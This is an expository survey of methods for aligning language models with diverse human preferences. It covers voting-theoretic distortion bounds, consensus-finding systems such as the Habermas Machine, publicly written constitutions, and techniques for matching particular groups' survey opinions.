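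The distortion depends on how reliably people's choices follow their values. In the analysis, a person prefers A to B with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where u is that person's own value and a larger β means fewer random choices. If each person makes only one comparison, and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99% of the time. The limit is then 2.53, so in the worst case even the best method achieves only about 40% of the possible value.

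The proof uses a small minority who value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at slightly more than 0. Since no one can choose a response more than 100% of the time, the minority's strong preference raises the special response's share of wins by less than its value to them would justify. With the right group sizes, every comparison between two responses splits 50 to 50, and no one can tell from the data which response is special.

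RLHF without the penalty does worse than this limit, but Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion grows no faster than β². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered this upper bound to twice the limit, or about 5.07 at β = 5.

With the penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when one response appears in most of the comparisons but the starting model hardly ever gives it. The other responses' scores then depend mainly on how often people prefer them to that response, which makes the scores a poor guide to which of the others people value more. Because the penalty prevents the model from giving the frequently compared response, the model has to choose among the others using these unreliable scores.

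Nash learning from human feedback reaches the theoretical limit with or without the penalty. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in a majority of comparisons, rather than using a single reward. But a good worst-case guarantee for the average does not always protect a minority. In the city, x beats both alternatives by 70 to 30, so Nash learning without a penalty would also give x every time.

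A method can do better if it is given the groups each user belongs to. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents one that achieves the same limit within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the ratio for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both are far below the theoretical worst cases, though choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing an answer.

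### What knowing the rater makes possible

Shirali and colleagues examined how much a developer would need to know about the people judging to maximise average value with direct alignment, a family of methods, including DPO, that don't use a separate reward model. They divide people into types, each with its own reward. Just knowing that the same person made two comparisons helps, because the developer can then estimate how much people's values vary and use that to partly correct DPO.

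With a judgment from every type on every pair of responses, a full solution exists. If a person values A above B by d, the Bradley-Terry model makes the odds of choosing A equal to e^d. The odds that all types choose A, as opposed to all choosing B, are the product of their separate odds:

e^(d₁) × e^(d₂) × … = e^(d₁ + d₂ + …)

If the types are equally common, the sum in the exponent equals the number of types times the difference in average value. A developer can therefore learn the right ranking from the comparisons on which all types agree.

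This method is consistent, meaning that it reaches the right answer with enough data, but it discards most of the data. If five types chose at random, they would all agree on only one comparison in 16. In the city, where nobody chooses at random, the two groups disagree about every pair, so the method would have no data to use. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any consistent method of this direct kind must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. A developer who wants to use all the data has to accept an approximate answer or give up direct training.

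The practical solution is to train a reward model for each type, average their scores and use the result to relabel the comparisons. This takes more computing and storage, and the developer must know who belongs to which type. It also makes the average score across types the goal. Some developers would prefer maximin, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, or a rule that gives groups influence in proportion to their size.

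Shirali and colleagues tested the consistent method on a Llama model with three types of simulated annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. It matched the true average reward in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. The gain is modest, and the researchers had to keep drawing simulated judgments until all three types agreed.

### Keeping the disagreement

Another approach keeps several reward models instead of merging them into one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward models that prefer the first equals the share of people who do. In the city, two models would match all three contests exactly: one that ranks the responses as group A does,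 with a weight of 0.7, and one that ranks them as group B does, with a weight of 0.3.

The method requires several people to judge the same pair of answers, but it doesn't require a record of who made each judgment. The first reward model learns from the percentage of people who preferred each answer instead of the majority vote. Each later model learns from the errors that remain, and the method then recalculates the weights. Developers can train a separate language model with each reward model. They can then show users all the answers, let users choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights.

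A perfectly calibrated set of reward models can be very hard to compute, but Halpern and colleagues proved that a small set can always come close, however many people it represents. On four datasets, one of which used scores from AI models instead of human judgments, two to four reward models matched the recorded percentages better than any single model that always picks a winner could. The improvement levelled off at around six models.

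Matching every pair still doesn't guarantee that the set represents real groups. The city's results also fit a set of three reward models:

| Ranking | Weight |
|---|---|
| x, then z, then y | 0.4 |
| x, then y, then z | 0.3 |
| z, then y, then x | 0.3 |

These weights also give 70 to 30 in every contest, but 30% of residents put y first and none of the models does. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot settle such questions. Richer data might settle them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of people requires rankings of at least three responses.

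### When pooling is harmless or right

Pooling does little harm when people nearly agree. Brodkey and colleagues proved that the loss within a group shrinks towards zero as its members come to share a favourite response, provided the model is free to give it. *PrefMoE* (2026) found that a single reward model did about as well as a mixture of specialised ones when ten fairly similar people supplied the judgments, but did much worse than the mixture with a more varied group of a hundred.

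Pooling is also the right approach when disagreement comes from mistakes. If ten people check the date of a treaty and two misread it, their misreading doesn't deserve a share of the answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled training ranks responses by average value if the variation in people's judgments follows the same pattern for every response, as random slips might. But pooling doesn't correct errors that people share. Raters sometimes prefer a fluent wrong answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and pooling more of their judgments only makes the reward model more confident in it. Fact-checking or expert judgments work better for such errors.

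Some apparent disagreement about values is noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without having a settled opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A method that preserved every recorded disagreement would also preserve answers from people who had no settled opinion.

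Whether pooling matters can depend on how a developer uses the results. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), the majority of experts and the majority of crowdworkers chose opposite winners in about one in eleven comparisons, yet both groups ranked six AI models in the same order. A developer choosing between those models could safely pool the judgments, but one training a model on the individual comparisons would teach it different things depending on which group they asked.

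*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that whether to pool people's judgments depends on why they were asked. They may stand in for the developer's judgment, provide evidence about a fact, or exercise a right to help decide how the model behaves. Averaging away their differences makes sense when there is one correct answer, but not when each person is entitled to a say. Since one response can raise both kinds of issue, the paper recommends collecting separate judgments for each. A developer could then pool opinions on whether a claim about traffic is accurate without pooling opinions on whether to close a street. The paper leaves open how much each kind of judgment should count in the final reward.

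## How can a model be aligned with a whole population deliberately?

In ordinary preference training, the reference population is whoever happened to supply the judgments, and the training method combines them by a voting rule that the developer may not have considered. To align a model with a population deliberately, the developer explicitly decides whom to ask and how to combine their answers. The first experiments asked small groups of people about one political question at a time, and later ones asked the public for general rules.

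### Statements that a group will approve

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a DeepMind language model, Chinchilla, to write statements that people with different opinions could accept. Their 3,211 participants, all in the UK, worked in 746 small groups. In the final version of the system, a round had five steps:

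1. Each participant wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads.
2. The language model read the opinions and drafted 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model took one participant's opinion and one candidate at a time and predicted how strongly that person would agree.
4. A welfare function combined the predictions for each candidate into one score for the group.
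5. The participants rated the candidate with the highest score on a seven-point scale.

The third step is the main difference from pooled training. Because the reward model uses a person's own opinion, it can score the same statement high for one person and low for another.

The welfare function then decides how to weigh them. If uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement and n is the number of people, the group's score is

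W = [ (1/n) · Σ uᵢ^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

where α sets how much the function favours the least satisfied. At α = 0, W is the average, and as α grows it approaches the lowest individual score. Suppose three people's predicted scores are 6, 6 and 2 for one statement and 4.5 each for another. The average favours the first statement and the lowest score favours the second. In the experiments, however, changing the welfare function made no measurable difference to people's ratings.

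The team trained the system in two rounds. They used statements that participants rated highly for quality as examples for the language model, and used the agreement ratings to train the reward model. Groups preferred the finished system's statements to those of an untrained Chinchilla more than 70% of the time. When participants compared their favourite machine statement with their favourite opinion from another member of the group, they preferred the machine's 65% of the time. This comparison favours the machine, because nobody had written those opinions as compromises. Finding agreement in a divided group is a harder test. In 40.8% of the rounds that began with people on both sides, the system produced at least one statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

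Two years later, much of the same team presented a successor, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The team tested the system with 5,734 people in the UK.

The new system let participants criticise the winning statement, then used their criticisms to write a revised one. It also replaced the welfare function with a simulated election. The reward model predicted how each person would rank the candidate statements, and a ranked-choice voting rule picked the winner. A later essay on the system, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, explains that this avoids comparing how strongly different people feel and gives them less incentive to exaggerate.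 The voting rule also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, so paraphrases can't change the outcome as they can with a Borda count.

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six, chose one member of each as mediator, and paid that person a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, and their statements were about 105 words long, compared with 126 for the machine's. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers accounted for length.

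People's views also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% before the discussion to 38.6% after. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, with no mediator.

The team then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert testimony, which most citizens' assemblies include, so these shifts came from participants' arguments and the machine's summaries of them.

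All of this happened in groups of about five people. Tessler and colleagues think newer models could take in hundreds of opinions at once, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people would still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. It therefore proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

### Principles written by the public

A group statement answers a single question, so the public has to supply more general rules to shape a model's behaviour in every conversation. Constitutional AI, a training method developed at Anthropic, can use such rules directly. An AI model picks whichever of two responses better follows a written list of principles, called a constitution, and these choices replace some human preference comparisons. Anthropic had written its own constitution, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In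 *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the American public to write another.

The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and after 30 votes, participants could add their own for others to vote on. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and anything hateful, irrelevant or incomprehensible, which left 275 statements.

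A simple count of votes would have let a large group outvote a smaller one. Polis instead sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote. It found two here, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement then gets a score for group-aware consensus:

consensus score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A has 65% of the participants and group B has 35%. If 98% of A and 45% of B support a statement, it has 79% support overall but scores only 0.44. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74.

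The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, which put the cutoff at 0.723. Since no group's support can exceed 100%, every principle included had the support of at least 72.3% of each group. A principle that both groups supported equally needed about 85% support in each.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper that compares AI alignment with legal reasoning, objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The cutoff was much stricter than a majority vote, and it gave the smaller opinion group a veto. But it protected only groups that Polis detected. If a religious minority made up 5% of each opinion group, a principle that all its members voted against could still score 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90.

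About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality, and making responses accessible, including to people with disabilities. Its principles also tended to describe what a model should do, while Anthropic's more often described what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, especially disability. It was also more willing to answer some controversial questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model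 declined to answer.

The public's model matched Americans slightly less well on OpinionQA, the collection of US poll questions, scoring two to three percentage points lower for every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, which made the model decline more often to give an opinion. A low score on an opinion poll therefore does not always mean that a model ignores what the public wants, since Americans may not want a chatbot to share their politics.

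The study did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. It also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, although many of the hardest disagreements are about such trade-offs.

### OpenAI's public consultation

OpenAI asked people to judge examples instead of proposing rules. Its rules are in the Model Spec, a long document describing how it wants its models to behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI reported on a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and roughly a third lived in the United States.

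Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranking four responses to each and explaining their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

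The 80% figure is hard to interpret. The reasoning model had already learned from data on human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so its agreement with people may come partly from that data rather than from the Model Spec. The figure is also an average over all participants, so it does not show whether people in some countries disagreed much more than others.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as how people wanted a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the manual method would be hard to scale.

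OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It refused to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and it postponed a decision on erotica for adults. OpenAI said its review had considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as mass political manipulation. It did not check with the participants that the final proposals reflected what they meant.

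The exercise looked for preferences that most participants shared and left disagreements among participants for future research. In 2026, OpenAI said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in collective alignment, but it does not appear to have published a second consultation of this kind.

### Does consensus hide minority views?

The main objection to these methods is that searching for agreement favors bland statements and leaves out whatever a minority cares about most. One example, which Bakker and colleagues picked at random from the statements on divisive questions, shows how this can happen. Two people thought speed limits were mostly fine, and a third wanted lower limits because fast driving causes pollution and deaths. The model's statement called the current limits appropriate and recommended stricter enforcement and more education about fuel efficiency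 and pollution. It included some of the third person's reasons but left out the proposal to lower the limits.

The researchers also tested whether the statements were just so inoffensive that anyone would accept them. They secretly left some participants' opinions out of the drafting. Those participants rated their agreement with the results 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale than people whose opinions were included, but rated the quality of the writing about the same. The statements therefore depended on what particular people had said. The difference was modest, but people who were left out often shared views with people who were included.

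Tessler and colleagues measured the influence of minorities more directly. They converted each opinion and group statement into numbers that represent its meaning, then used these to place it on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. A statement's position showed how much weight it gave each side. On average, the minority made up 29% of a divided group and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement, in proportion to its size. After the criticisms, its weight rose to 0.36. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of human mediators, which is evidence against blandness. The judges saw no difference in how well the two included the minority's view.

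Participants' own opinions tended to move the other way. The majority gained supporters in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that this happened because people had seen more statements favouring the majority. The minority may have heard better arguments or given in to social pressure, and these measurements cannot show which.

The results also define a minority narrowly, as the smaller side in a group of about five people discussing one question. A community that makes up 5% of the population would have no members in about three-quarters of randomly chosen groups of five. The experiments therefore show that the machine can give dissenters in a group a fair share of influence, but they provide little evidence about small communities that are rarely represented in such groups.

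*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas never meant deliberation to be structured around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it because it describes their disagreement fairly. This is possible, but the system selects statements based on approval and does not check whether they include every view.

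### Rewarding a range of views

A developer can instead train a model to set out several views. This is the aim of Overton pluralism, and Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, turned it into a reward. For each situation in their dataset they had a list of reference views. During training, the model writes several responses to the same question, and a program scores each one:

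reward = up to 1.5 for coverage + up to 0.3 for uniqueness + up to 0.2 for format

Coverage is the share of the reference views that appear in the response. Uniqueness is the share of the response's views that are distinct from one another. The training algorithm then raises the probability of responses that score above the average for that question.

Suppose the reference list for car-free streets contains five views, about air quality, shop trade, disabled access, deliveries and commuting. A response presents four views, one about air quality, one about disabled access and two that say nearly the same thing about shop trade. Its coverage is 3/5 and its uniqueness is 3/4. The program matches each view in the response to at most one view on the list, to prevent the model from getting credit twice for the same idea.

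Without the uniqueness reward, the model's responses kept getting longer during training, because listing more views, even repetitive ones, was an easy way to raise coverage. Adding the reward made their length level off.

The researchers compared their trained models with others that they had simply asked to present several views. They used their own test, which measures how well a response expresses the reference views, and a separate benchmark called OP-Bench:

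| Model | Fu and colleagues' test (0 to 100) | OP-Bench (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with the reward | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training greatly improved the small Qwen model, which overtook GPT-5.4 on the researchers' own test but not on OP-Bench. Part of its lead on the first test probably comes from training on the same kind of data.

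Unlike a search for consensus, this reward counts every view on the list equally, however few people hold it. But minority views may be left off the list. An AI model wrote the reference views and people checked them afterwards, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these views may favour the values of majorities. The method could be used to align a model with a whole population if the list came from a representative sample of people, as the principles in Collective Constitutional AI did.

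### Keeping up with changing opinion

A consultation records what people think at one moment. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field of AI had built a system at once and aligned it with their own values. People today would find many of those values repressive, and widespread use of the system might have slowed the move away from them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, explore this risk, called value lock-in, in a mathematical model. Each simulated person has an assistant that learns from the person's past values and pulls the person back towards them. If the pull does not adapt, people's values can fall behind when circumstances change.

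Repeating all of preference training whenever opinion shifts would be expensive. Freedman's three-stage method avoids this by separating what changes from what can stay the same.

The first stage uses a large set of preference comparisons to learn a few reward functions that everyone shares. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(response) = w₁v₁(response) + w₂v₂(response) + …

The v's are the shared functions and the w's are that person's weights. For example, one function might measure how much respect for authority a response shows, which some people weigh heavily and others count against the response.

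In the second stage, a sample of these personal reward models acts as a jury. The language model generates several responses, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule determines the winner. Unlike pooled training, this leaves a record of how each juror voted, and a developer can change the jury or the voting rule without retraining the language model.

The third stage updates the jury. New participants answer a small set of questions, and the developer works out only their weights. The shared functions stay fixed, so this takes far less data and computation than starting again.

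No one has preference data from the future, so Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the past. Freedman gave them weights on six moral concerns (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity), chosen by hand to represent the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The simulated jurors voted on responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Juries from different centuries usually chose different responses, as expected from the way Freedman set them up.

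The choice of voting rule mattered more when the jury mixed centuries. Four voting rules picked the same winner in seven of nine cases when jurors came from a single century, but for only one of the three questions when they came from all three. On gender equality and marriage, the two rules that depend on first choices picked the 16th-century jury's favourite most often, while the Borda count and the Copeland rule picked the 20th-century jury's favourite most often. This is probably because the 16th-century jurors agreed with one another much more than the others did, so their first choices were concentrated on one response. A response favoured by a united third of the jury could therefore beat one with broader support, or lose to it, depending on the rule.

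Freedman also calculated how far a jury can fall behind the population. Suppose the developer recruits new jurors at regular intervals and keeps those from the last ω rounds, and the population's values move by no more than δ between rounds. The error is then at most

error in estimating jurors' weights + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ / 2

The last term is the error from keeping older jurors. With five rounds of jurors, the average juror joined two rounds ago, so the jury's values are out of date by at most 2δ. Keeping jurors for longer reduces the sampling error by making the jury larger, but also makes its values more out of date. A developer who can estimate both effects can calculate the best number of rounds to keep.

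The guarantee covers only changes that the shared functions can express. If people begin to disagree about something that did not matter when the developer learned those functions, such as whether AI systems deserve moral concern, reweighting the old functions may not capture the disagreement. The developer would then have to collect a large new dataset and learn the functions again.

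## How is a model aligned with one community?

To align a model with one community, a developer needs to know who belongs to it and what its members want that other people don't. A search for broad agreement doesn't require this information. The developer can name the group in the prompt, show the model examples of the group's judgments, train the model on the group's answers or feedback, or combine several models that each specialise in one community. Each of these methods generally takes more resources than the one before.

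### Naming the group

The simplest method needs no data about the group. The developer or the user adds a line such as "answer as a person from Egypt", and the model relies on whatever it learned about Egyptians from its training text. It is hard to tell whether this works, because a model can change its answers a lot without getting closer to the group's.

Suppose everyone in a suburb would answer "not much" when asked how far the city should expand its car-free streets. The model's default answer is "a fair amount". Prompting it to answer for the suburb changes its answer to "not at all". The answer has moved two steps along the scale but is still one step away from the residents' answer.

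*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* therefore measures movement and improvement separately. If d is the distance between two answers, or between an answer and the spread of answers in a group, then

movement = d(answer with the group named, default answer)

gain = d(default answer, group's answers) − d(answer with the group named, group's answers)

The gain is positive if the model moved towards the group and negative if it moved away. The gain can't exceed the movement. In the suburb, the movement is two-thirds of the scale and the gain is zero.

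The experiment tried four kinds of prompt and compared the results with the answers of World Values Survey respondents. In each cell, the first number is the movement and the second is the gain:

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks in the country's language | 0.137 / −0.005 | 0.105 / −0.010 | 0.128 / 0.012 | 0.128 / −0.034 |
| Says the user is from the country | 0.166 / 0.007 | 0.150 / 0.018 | 0.168 / 0.038 | 0.169 / −0.007 |
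| Asks the model to answer as a person from there | 0.193 / 0.031 | 0.192 / 0.019 | 0.216 / 0.059 | 0.216 / 0.020 |
| Asks how a person from there would answer | 0.261 / 0.073 | 0.209 / 0.019 | 0.238 / 0.075 | 0.255 / 0.034 |

Most of the movement in the models' answers did not bring them closer to the country's. GPT-5.4 did best when asked for a prediction, but its gain was still 28% of its movement, and its distance from the country's answers fell from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance was unavoidable because the model gave a single answer to each question, which can't match a country whose people disagree. The gains came mainly on religion, gender roles and work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

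Asking for a prediction suits a researcher who wants to know what Egyptians think. An Egyptian using a chatbot is more likely to mention the country in passing, which produced almost no gain for GPT-5.4. It isn't obvious that a passing mention should produce a gain, since many users would not want a chatbot to guess their opinions from their nationality.

Prompting a model with a group's name works no better for groups within a country. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tested 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys, with groups defined by traits such as region, income and political ideology. They used OpinionQA's alignment score, expressed as a percentage. The way they asked for answers affected the score far more than naming the group did. When they asked the strongest model in each of five families to state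 the percentages for each answer, naming the group raised the average score from 80.1 to 81.1. When they sampled five single answers instead, the average was 64.0 with or without the group's name.

### Learning from a few examples

The next method needs a small sample of the group's judgments, such as its answers to a few poll questions. Putting these judgments in the prompt has worked poorly in several tests. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) found that adding examples to the prompt made two models match US groups less closely than they did by default.

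Group Preference Optimization introduces a method of the same name, GPO, that leaves the language model unchanged. It trains a small separate network on many groups' opinions to predict the rest of a group's opinions from a few of them. The network is a transformer, the same design language models use, but it takes in opinions instead of words.

The training data comes from surveys. Each possible answer to each question becomes one item with two parts. The first, x, is a list of numbers that the language model uses to represent the text of the question and answer. The second, y, is the share of the group that chose the answer. The question about car-free streets has four options, so a group of suburban residents would supply four items, with shares of perhaps 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. Training then repeats four steps:

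1. Pick one of the training groups at random.
2. Split its items at random into a context, where the network receives both x and y, and targets, where it receives only x.
3. Have the network predict the missing shares.
4. Adjust the network to make the true shares more probable, then pick another group.

If items 1 to m are the context and items m + 1 to n are the targets, training maximises

Σ log p(yᵢ | x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₘ), summed over the targets i = m + 1, …, n

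All the answers to one question stay on the same side of the split between context and targets, because otherwise the network could calculate a missing share by subtracting the others from 100%. The size of the context varies from round to round so that the network learns to work with few examples as well as many. The order of the examples doesn't affect the predictions, since the order of questions in a survey carries no information about the group. Each prediction can use the context but not the other targets.

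For a new group, the developer gives the network the group's answers to 15 or 20 questions as context. The network then predicts how the group would judge other answers, with no further training. The developer can use these predictions as a reward function, either to pick the best of several responses or to score responses in RLHF.

The tests of GPO are dated because they used two small models from 2023, Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 13B. Zhao and colleagues trained GPO's network on 40%, 60% or 80% of 22 US demographic groups in OpinionQA, then tested it on the rest. They compared it with seven alternatives, including a uniform guess, naming the group, fine-tuning the language model separately for each group, and training a separate reward model for each group. On the US groups, GPO's alignment score was on average 7.1% higher than that of the closest competitor, which fine-tuned the whole language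 model to learn from examples in its prompt. On 14 countries in GlobalOpinionQA, GPO beat the second-best method by 8.4%. Fine-tuning the whole language model also took about 4.7 times as long as training GPO's network.

The most informative comparison is with the separate reward models, which had the same 15 to 20 examples but did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because they fitted those few examples too closely. GPO could do more with so little data because it had already learned from other groups which opinions tend to go together. A group with an unusual combination of opinions would presumably benefit less.

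These tests measured only how well the network predicted survey answers. Zhao and colleagues did not use it to train a model that writes full responses, so they did not test how well it works as a reward function for ordinary conversation.

Later researchers have tried to make language models themselves better at using examples. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025) presents Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on many tasks where it must infer a pattern from examples in the prompt. *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift* (2026) describes a system that looks up a country's answers to related World Values Survey questions and uses them to predict its answer to a new one. After the system was trained with rewards based on survey data, its predictions were up to 44% closer to countries' real answers than those of strong alternatives.

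### Correcting the model's estimates

Kambhatla and colleagues used survey data in a much simpler way. They learned a correction for the language model's estimates and left the model itself unchanged. Suppose a model's estimates for a group's answers to a question are 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%, while the real figures are 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. Each estimate is paired with the real figure for the same answer, so 60 is paired with 25. They fit a regression to such pairs, use it to correct the model's estimates, and then rescale the corrected figures to add up to 100%.

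The correction raised the alignment score in 94.8% of the combinations of model, survey and method that Kambhatla and colleagues tried, and the average improvement was 16.3%. The error usually came close to its minimum after 1 to 10 examples, each consisting of one group's full set of answer shares for one question.

However, most of this improvement comes from making the model's estimates less extreme, which brings them closer to people in general, and not from matching particular groups. The regression receives only the model's estimate for an answer, without the question or the name of the group, so if the prompt doesn't name a group either, the corrected estimates are the same for every group. These identical estimates still scored 85.1 on average, compared with 86.2 when the prompt named the group. Naming the group helped more on the World Values Survey, where it raised the corrected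 score from 81.1 to 83.9.

Scores also fell for some groups, which the average does not show. With no group in the prompt, the correction raised the score for South America from 73.3 to 83.9 and for Central Africa from 69.7 to 81.1. It lowered the score for Northern Europe from 86.2 to 84.1, and for Australia and New Zealand from 85.6 to 82.6. The correction tended to raise scores for the groups that the models had matched worst and lower them for those they had matched best. Kambhatla and colleagues expect that a separate correction for each group would work better, but did not test this.

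### Training on survey answers

With enough survey data, a developer can train the language model itself. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues built a dataset for this called SubPOP, described in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025). Its training set has 3,229 questions from Pew surveys that OpinionQA does not include, with answers from 22 US groups. This gives about 70,000 examples, each pairing a group with the shares of its members who chose each answer to a question.

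For each pair, the model receives the question and a description of the group, such as people who live in the South, and gives a probability for each answer. Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the group's shares p and the model's probabilities q:

Σ p · log(p / q), summed over the answers

The penalty is heaviest when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people in the group chose. Training a model only to name the most common answer would not penalize low probabilities for other popular answers, so this penalty should preserve more of the disagreement within the group.

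Suh and colleagues tested four models on OpinionQA and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. These are the average Wasserstein distances from the groups' real answers for the largest model, Llama-3-70B, where lower is better:

| Method | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Five similar questions as examples in the prompt | 0.166 | 0.182 |
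| Naming the group, best of three wordings | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Training on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampling the human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row shows how much the human results vary by chance, so no method is likely to do much better. Training reduced the distance by about a third on OpinionQA and 40% on the General Social Survey compared with naming the group. Closing the rest of the gap could take much more data. Suh and colleagues estimate that a smaller model, Mistral-7B, would need 25 times as much data, or more than 80,000 survey questions, to bring its distance on OpinionQA down from 0.096 to 0.07.

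A drop in distance could mean that the model now follows the group named in its prompt, or only that it has become more like Americans in general. To tell which, the researchers gave the model one group's name and compared its predictions with another group's real answers. If the model follows the name, its predictions should fit the named group best and fit other groups worse the more they differ from it. Across six levels of education, Llama-2-7B showed this pattern after training but not before, even though its training data included only two of the levels. This is much better evidence of targeted alignment than a drop in average distance.

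A model can match a group's answers to each question separately and still portray the group unrealistically. In a real population, answers to different questions are correlated. For example, people who often attend religious services may also hold particular views on marriage. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared these correlations in the World Values Survey with those in models' answers. A model fine-tuned on demographic data came closer to the share of people who gave each answer, but a model told to play a member of the group reproduced the correlations slightly better, though neither matched the human pattern. A developer who wants to simulate how a group's members think across several topics therefore can't rely on good scores for individual questions.

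*DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines groups more narrowly. It describes each World Values Survey respondent by 11 characteristics, including country, age, income, occupation, education and religion. When people with the same profile gave different answers to a question, the researchers discarded that profile's answers to it, which removed about 9.2% of the samples. They kept 56,152 samples covering 10 countries and 16 questions about values.

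The model learns to reason from the profile to an answer. It identifies which characteristics matter for the question, compares the options and chooses one. Reinforcement learning rewards it when the choice matches the survey. On 6,240 samples with profiles that did not appear in training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way matched the survey 48.6% of the time. Without this training, GPT-4o scored 48.5% and the open model DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 45.1%. A 4-billion-parameter version improved from 44.3% to 47.9% with training. Instructing that model to reason the same way without training it lowered its score to 43.5%, so the improvement did not come from the instructions alone.

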